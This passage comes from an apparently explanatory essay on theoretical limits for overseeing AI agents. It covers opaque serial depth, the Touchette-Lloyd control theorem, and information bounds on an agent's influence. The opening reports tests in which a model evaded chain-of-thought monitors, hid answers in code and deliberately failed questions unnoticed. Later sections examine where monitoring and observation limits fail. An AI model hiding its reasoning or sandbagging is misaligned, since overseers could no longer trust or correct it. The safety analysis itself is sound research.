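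OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its chain of thought better and includes less incriminating information in it. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. In one test without an instruction to evade monitors, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned only that a monitor would read its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings it wrote none. A second monitor that also saw the model's actions caught every attack.

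Another of OpenAI's tests supports the argument from depth. OpenAI picked mathematics problems that Astra could solve only by writing between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, then asked it to solve them secretly during a programming task and hide the answers in its code. Astra solved some of the problems, but a monitor with access to everything detected the hidden work every time. OpenAI takes this as a sign that evasion may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. However, OpenAI chose the problems because they needed writing, and the next model may solve some of them in a single pass.

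### What the bound excludes

Opaque serial depth does well on test (a) because it describes the model as developers run it, whichever optimiser trained the weights. But the calculation has to cover everything the system does, including memory that persists between conversations and any channel through which copies of a model exchange raw numbers instead of text.

Anyone who knows the architecture can compute the bound without the weights, even before training begins, so it passes test (b). But an inspector who can only send prompts to the model can't compute it. For novel designs, the result also depends on a judgement about what counts as readable, whereas Carnot's limit depends only on two temperatures.

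The bound is strongest on test (c) because it holds for every setting of the weights, including one that an adversary chose. For the same reason, it can't be used to distinguish a trustworthy model from a treacherous one with the same architecture.

Test (d) is harder, and it depends on how many steps a harm requires. The bound does rule out some computations. For example, there is no known shortcut for applying the kind of scrambling function that websites use to protect passwords to its own output a million times, so doing it takes at least a million sequential steps. A transformer with a depth of 17,000 can't do that in one pass. If a model gave the right answer for a new input without writing anything down or using a tool, an auditor could conclude that the computation had happened somewhere else.

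Sheffield and colleagues argue that the most worrying tasks, such as setting up an unauthorised copy of a model inside a company, need long chains of thought because they involve developing and revising a strategy. This is plausible, but nobody has proved a minimum number of steps for any such task, and several thousand steps between written tokens leave room for a lot of reasoning. A plan that training has already stored in the weights might need very few steps. Getting a multiple-choice question wrong on purpose also takes hardly any, and in OpenAI's tests Astra could do that without its monitor noticing.

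## How much information an agent needs to steer its environment

Opaque serial depth limits how much a model can work out between written tokens. A model that acts on the world, for example by running commands on a company's servers, also needs information about the state of those servers, however well it reasons. Touchette and Lloyd proved in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (1999) that each bit an agent learns about a system lets it remove at most one more bit of the system's entropy than the best uninformed action could. The theorem comes from control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, and applies to anything that chooses actions, including a language model.

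### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Let $X$ be the state of the world before the agent acts, $A$ the action and $X'$ the state afterwards. The world's dynamics give the probability of each $X'$ for every combination of $X$ and $A$. An agent that steers well brings the world from many possible starting states to a few final ones, so the theorem measures steering by the drop in entropy, $\Delta H = H(X) - H(X')$:

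$$\Delta H \;\le\; \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I(X;A).$$

The mutual information $I(X;A)$ is the number of bits that the action reveals about the starting state. It is zero for a *blind* agent, which chooses its action without observing anything. $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is the largest drop in entropy that any blind agent can cause from any starting distribution of states. The term is needed because some actions reduce entropy without any information about the state, as when pulling the plug empties a bath whatever the water level was.

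In a follow-up paper, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gave a proof in four steps:

1. Pick one action $a$ and consider only the cases in which the agent takes it. In those cases the state has the distribution $p(x\mid a)$, and the agent behaves exactly like a blind agent that always takes $a$. Therefore $H(X\mid a) - H(X'\mid a) \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}}$.
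2. Average over the actions, which gives $H(X'\mid A) \ge H(X\mid A) - \Delta H_{\text{blind}}$.
3. Knowing the action cannot increase uncertainty on average, so $H(X') \ge H(X'\mid A)$.
4. Combine the two inequalities and subtract from $H(X)$. This gives $\Delta H \le H(X) - H(X\mid A) + \Delta H_{\text{blind}}$, and $H(X) - H(X\mid A)$ is $I(X;A)$.

Their original proof treated the system, the agent and the surroundings as a closed whole whose entropy stays constant. They compared the agent to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that lowers the entropy of a gas by watching and sorting its molecules.

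A small example reaches the bound. Let $X$ be two random bits, let the agent choose two bits $A$, and let the new state be $X' = X \oplus A$, where $\oplus$ (xor) flips the bits of $X$ where $A$ has a 1. Any fixed action only shuffles the four states, so $\Delta H_{\text{blind}} = 0$.

| Agent | Possible final states | Entropy removed (bits) | $I(X;A)$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays 01 | All four | 0 | 0 |
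| Sees the first bit and copies it, then plays 0 | 00 and 01 | 1 | 1 |
| Sees both bits and copies them | 00 | 2 | 2 |

An agent can waste what it learns, so MIT News overstated the result in 2000 when it reported that every bit of information brings a corresponding reduction in uncertainty. Suppose a room's temperature differs from the target by a normally distributed error with variance 1, and the thermometer's own error also has variance 1. Each reading carries half a bit of information about the room. A thermostat that corrects by the full measured difference replaces the room's error with the thermometer's and removes no entropy. If it corrects by half that difference, the variance falls to ½ and it removes exactly half a bit.

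### Starting states and repeated actions

The blind term has to allow any starting distribution, or the theorem would be false. Suppose a world has 32 states, and the agent tries to name the current one. If it is right, the world moves to state 0. If it is wrong, the world moves at random to one of the other 31. The world starts in one of two states with equal probability. An agent that learns which one, using one bit of information, can always reach state 0 and remove one bit of entropy. A blind agent guesses wrong half the time and raises the entropy by about 2.5 bits. One bit of information therefore gives an improvement of about 3.5 bits over that blind agent. The theorem still holds because a blind agent that starts from a single known state can name it, so $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is 0.

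$\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ can also be negative, when every available action spreads out the states the world could be in. If each step doubles the range of possible states, a blind agent's uncertainty grows by one bit per step, and an agent has to learn at least one bit per step to stop that growth. Touchette and Lloyd worked this out for a standard chaotic equation. An agent whose sensor delivers less than one bit per step cannot keep such a system under control, however well it chooses its actions.

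*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) makes explicit that the theorem covers a single action. Summing the one-step bounds gives a valid bound for an agent that acts many times, but each step adds another blind term. A different multi-step version compares the agent with the best blind sequence of actions. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls this version "very weak". It guarantees only that some strategy obeys the bound, because it ignores correlations between earlier measurements and the current action. Touchette and Lloyd's own remedy conditions every term on the agent's past actions, so each step counts only new information.

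### One observed bit and a locked door

AI safety researchers often measure an agent's success in *bits of optimisation*. *Measuring Optimization Power* defines the number of bits as the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability that a random choice would do at least as well. An agent that achieves an outcome in the best 1/1,024 of all possibilities has exerted 10 bits of optimisation.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked how many bits of optimisation one bit of observation can unlock. The xor example suggests one, and he first conjectured a similar limit. He then found a counterexample in which a world contains a random password and 1,000 random bits of content. The agent submits a guess and a message. If the guess is right, the message replaces the content, and otherwise nothing changes.

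| Password | Entropy removed without seeing it | Entropy removed after seeing it | Touchette–Lloyd limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 500 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,001 bits |
| 50 bits | About $10^{-12}$ bits | 1,000 bits | 1,050 bits |

With the one-bit password, a single observed bit is worth 500 bits of entropy. The content could be any length, so the bit's value has no upper limit. In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr s (2023) reached the same answer, "arbitrarily many", using a similar rule on a string of bits.

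The password world satisfies the theorem only because the blind term is so large. That term is calculated from the starting distribution that is best for the blind agent, which can be one where the password is always the one it guesses. This makes $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ 1,000 bits, so we can't tell from the theorem whether the agent used any information.

Each extra bit an agent sees of a 50-bit password doubles its chance of guessing the whole password. It guesses right a quarter of the time with 48 bits and half the time with 49. Entropy reduction doesn't always double with each extra bit, since one bit in the xor world takes the reduction from 0 to 1.

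Several people tried to restore a limit. One suggestion is to count the optimisation that went into the lock, since somebody had to build a world in which a short password controls a large resource. A thief who steals a wealthy player's login in an online game takes over years of that player's work, but on this accounting adds only a few bits. However, an auditor who wants to know what damage a stolen password could do also has to count the resource, whoever accumulated it.

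Another suggestion is to count entropy over the whole world, but a limit on the total doesn't limit what an agent does to the part we care about. If every action only rearranges states, as physical laws do at the smallest scale, $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is zero and each bit of information removes at most one bit in total. The right password could still swap the 1,000 scrambled bits with 1,000 blank ones stored elsewhere, which would clear the content and leave the total entropy unchanged. Counting the agent as part of the world causes a further problem, because the information its policy shares with that world then equals the policy's own entropy.

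The third proposal is to exclude worlds with locks. No general rule can do this, since people build real locks, but it may be possible to show that a world with randomly chosen dynamics is unlikely to contain one. That would require a precise definition of a lock. The result would also offer little reassurance about AI safety, because AI agents operate in computer systems full of passwords, access keys and administrator accounts.

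### From low entropy to a stated goal

Entropy measures how predictable the outcome is, regardless of whether anybody wants it. Wentworth showed how to connect it to goals. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes his method, which turns a utility function $u$ into a probability distribution $q$ that favours the outcomes with high utility. With $q(x)$ proportional to $2^{u(x)}$, maximising expected utility is the same as minimising

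$$-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x) = H(p) + D(p\,\Vert\,q),$$

where $p$ is the distribution of outcomes the agent produces and $D(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, the *KL divergence*, measures how far $p$ is from $q$. Low entropy is therefore only half of what a goal-directed agent needs.

Simply replacing entropy with expected utility in the Touchette–Lloyd theorem gives a useless result. Expected utility is an average over pairs of states and actions, so a blind agent that can choose its starting state picks the best pair. No informed agent can beat that, so the information term never matters.

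An extension from August 2026 avoids this by keeping the starting distribution fixed. Let $g(y\mid x)$ be the distribution of outcomes $y$ that we want when the state is $x$, and let $P(y\mid x)$ be the distribution the agent achieves. The agent's loss is the average of $D(g\,\Vert\,P)$ over the starting states. If $L_{\text{blind}}$ is the lowest loss that any blind agent can achieve, then an agent that meets the goal perfectly must satisfy

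$$I(X;A) \ge L_{\text{blind}}.$$

We can see why by replacing the agent with a blind copy that takes each action as often as the agent does overall. The average divergence between the agent's choice of action and the copy's is $I(X;A)$. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between their outcomes is no larger. The perfect agent's outcomes match $g$, so the copy's loss is at most $I(X;A)$. The best blind agent does at least as well as the copy, so its loss is also at most $I(X;A)$.

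For example, suppose an agent has to run an errand and it rains half the time. It can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home, and it succeeds only if it goes out with an umbrella in the rain or without one when it's dry. The best blind agent tosses a coin and has a loss of 1 bit, so an agent that always succeeds must have at least 1 bit of information about the weather. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem gives no lower limit here, because a blind agent can make the outcome perfectly predictable by staying at home.

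The 2026 inequality has a correction term for imperfect agents. In the umbrella example, the same data-processing argument shows directly that an agent succeeding 99% of the time needs at least 0.92 bits.

The extension also covers a baseline agent that can see some of the information, and it gives a method for computing that agent's lowest loss. The method assumes that some available action can produce every outcome the goal asks for. It starts with all actions equally likely and repeatedly gives more weight to those that produce the wanted outcomes. After $t$ rounds, the loss is within $(\log_2 m)/t$ bits of the minimum, where $m$ is the number of actions. For the three actions in the umbrella example, 100 rounds bring the loss within 0.016 bits. But the calculation needs the probability of every outcome under every action, which an auditor rarely has for a real environment.

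### What an optimal policy reveals about its world

An agent also needs to know how the world responds to its actions, which it may have learned long before it acts. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) quantifies how much of this knowledge an optimal agent's behaviour contains.

Their world has $n$ states, and the agent has $m$ actions. For each state and action, a list of probabilities determines where the world goes next. At the start, an observer knows nothing about these probabilities and considers every possible set of them equally likely. The agent's *policy* assigns one action to each state, so there are $m^n$ possible policies. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible, and the reward depends only on the state and is not the same everywhere. If the observer then learns which policy is optimal,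 the amount of information gained about the world is exactly

$$I(\text{world};\text{optimal policy}) = n\log_2 m\ \text{bits}.$$

The proof shows that the policies divide the space of possible worlds into $m^n$ parts of equal size, one for each policy. Take any world in which one policy is best. In every state where a second policy would act differently, swap the effects of the two actions. The second policy is now best in the altered world, and the swap doesn't change the volume of any set of worlds, so the two policies are best in equally many. Exact ties are possible but take up zero volume. Learning the best policy therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of $m^n$. The result holds whether the agent adds up its rewards over a fixed period, discounts later ones, or averages them over unlimited time. (If it counts only the first step, every state must also be a possible starting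 point.)

An agent does not need a full model of the world to reach a single goal optimally. If a warehouse robot has 1,000 possible positions and four moves at each, its optimal policy can be written in 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes. The warehouse has almost 4 million independent transition probabilities, so the policy contains very little information about most of them.

More general abilities require more knowledge. Richens, Everitt and Abel proved in *General agents need world models* (2025) that any agent able to handle a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They also gave a method for extracting this model from the agent's choices. The method offers the agent a choice between two bets, for instance that a certain action will lead to a certain state at most $r$ times in 100 attempts, or more than $r$ times. The value of $r$ at which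 a competent agent switches bets reveals its estimate of the probability that the action leads to that state.

Harwood and colleagues' formula also implies a limit on what a network of a given size can do. In a world with a billion states and eight actions, an optimal policy contains 3 billion bits. GPT-2-small, at 16 bits per parameter, can store about 2 billion, so it could be optimal in only a tiny fraction of such worlds. This limit applies only to optimal policies. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a nearly optimal policy must contain, and it could be far less.

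The other assumptions are also restrictive. The agent sees the whole state, has no memory and never acts at random. The result extends to other prior beliefs only if relabelling the actions leaves those beliefs unchanged, so the observer can't know beforehand that "forward" usually moves the robot forward. Real environments have regularities like this, and a network can use them to store a good policy in much less space.

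### Could limited information cap an agent's influence?

The arguments above suggest a safety measure, which is to restrict what an agent can observe so that it can't steer towards a harmful outcome. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem doesn't support this well when the world contains locks, but a simpler argument gives a bound that survives them. Suppose an agent's only information about its current situation is a message of at most $k$ bits. A blind agent could guess the message at random and would be right at least once in $2^k$ tries. Whenever it was right, it would do as well as the informed agent. Therefore

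$$\Pr[\text{harm}] \;\le\; 2^k\,\Pr\nolimits_{\text{blind}}[\text{harm}],$$

where the second probability belongs to the blind agent most likely to cause the harm. The bound multiplies a baseline probability, like the bound in differential privacy, and it holds for every agent and every kind of harm.

The bound is useful only for very small $k$. Suppose the best blind agent would cause some harm with probability one in a billion. With 10 bits of observation, the bound rises to about one in a million, and with 30 bits it no longer limits the probability at all. A language model's input can carry up to about 16 bits per token, so two tokens can be enough to remove the limit. Agents that read web pages and emails take in far more than that.

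The limit also has to apply to each message rather than to the average amount of information. Consider two agents facing a 20-bit password:

- One always sees a single bit of it. It guesses the rest and succeeds about twice in a million attempts.
- The other sees the whole password one time in 20 and nothing otherwise. It also receives one bit on average, but it succeeds at least 5% of the time.

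Since mutual information is an average, a developer who limited $I(X;A)$ to one bit would permit both agents.

Knowledge already in the weights is another gap. Many routers ship with factory passwords that the manufacturers publish in online manuals. A model trained on those manuals may break into a router without observing anything. If we count the password as unknown, $I(X;A)$ has to include what the model learned in training, which could run to billions of bits. If we count it as known, the blind term already includes the break-in. Either way, restricting what the deployed model can see doesn't prevent the break-in.

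Some harms also need hardly any steering. A single command can wipe a disk, which removes a lot of entropy without using any information about its contents. Other harms, such as flooding a network with random traffic or scrambling a hospital's records, raise entropy, and the theorem only limits how far an agent can lower it. Information limits are better suited to harms that require precision, such as finding one vulnerable machine among millions or holding an unstable process at a dangerous setting.

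A restriction could still work for an agent with a narrow job. Suppose a controller for a chemical plant's valve receives one temperature reading a minute, rounded to one of 16 values. Each reading carries at most 4 bits, so ten readings carry at most 40 bits, which already permits a factor of $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. The restriction would therefore have to cover the agent's whole period of operation, including anything it can remember.

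### The four tests applied to steering

The Touchette–Lloyd theorem passes test (a) because it makes no assumptions about how the agent works or how it was trained. Applying it to an agent that acts repeatedly requires tracking what the agent has already learned. The result on optimal policies fails test (a) because real agents are not optimal and rarely see the whole state of the world.

Test (b) is harder than it looks. Neither result requires understanding the agent's internals, but both depend on the environment. To calculate $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$, an auditor would need to know the outcome of every action in every state, and nobody has such a list for a company's computer network. The number of bits an agent receives is easy to measure, but the password world shows that an auditor may learn little from that number alone.

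The theorem fully passes test (c) because it covers every agent, including any that an adversary designs. The bound with the factor $2^k$ also fully passes this test.

The theorem itself fails test (d) because entropy is not a measure of harm. The $2^k$ bound does limit the probability of a specific harm. It can rule out that harm for an agent that sees very little of the world, if someone can show how unlikely the harm would be if the agent saw nothing. For a large language model, this requires knowing what the model has already learned about the target.
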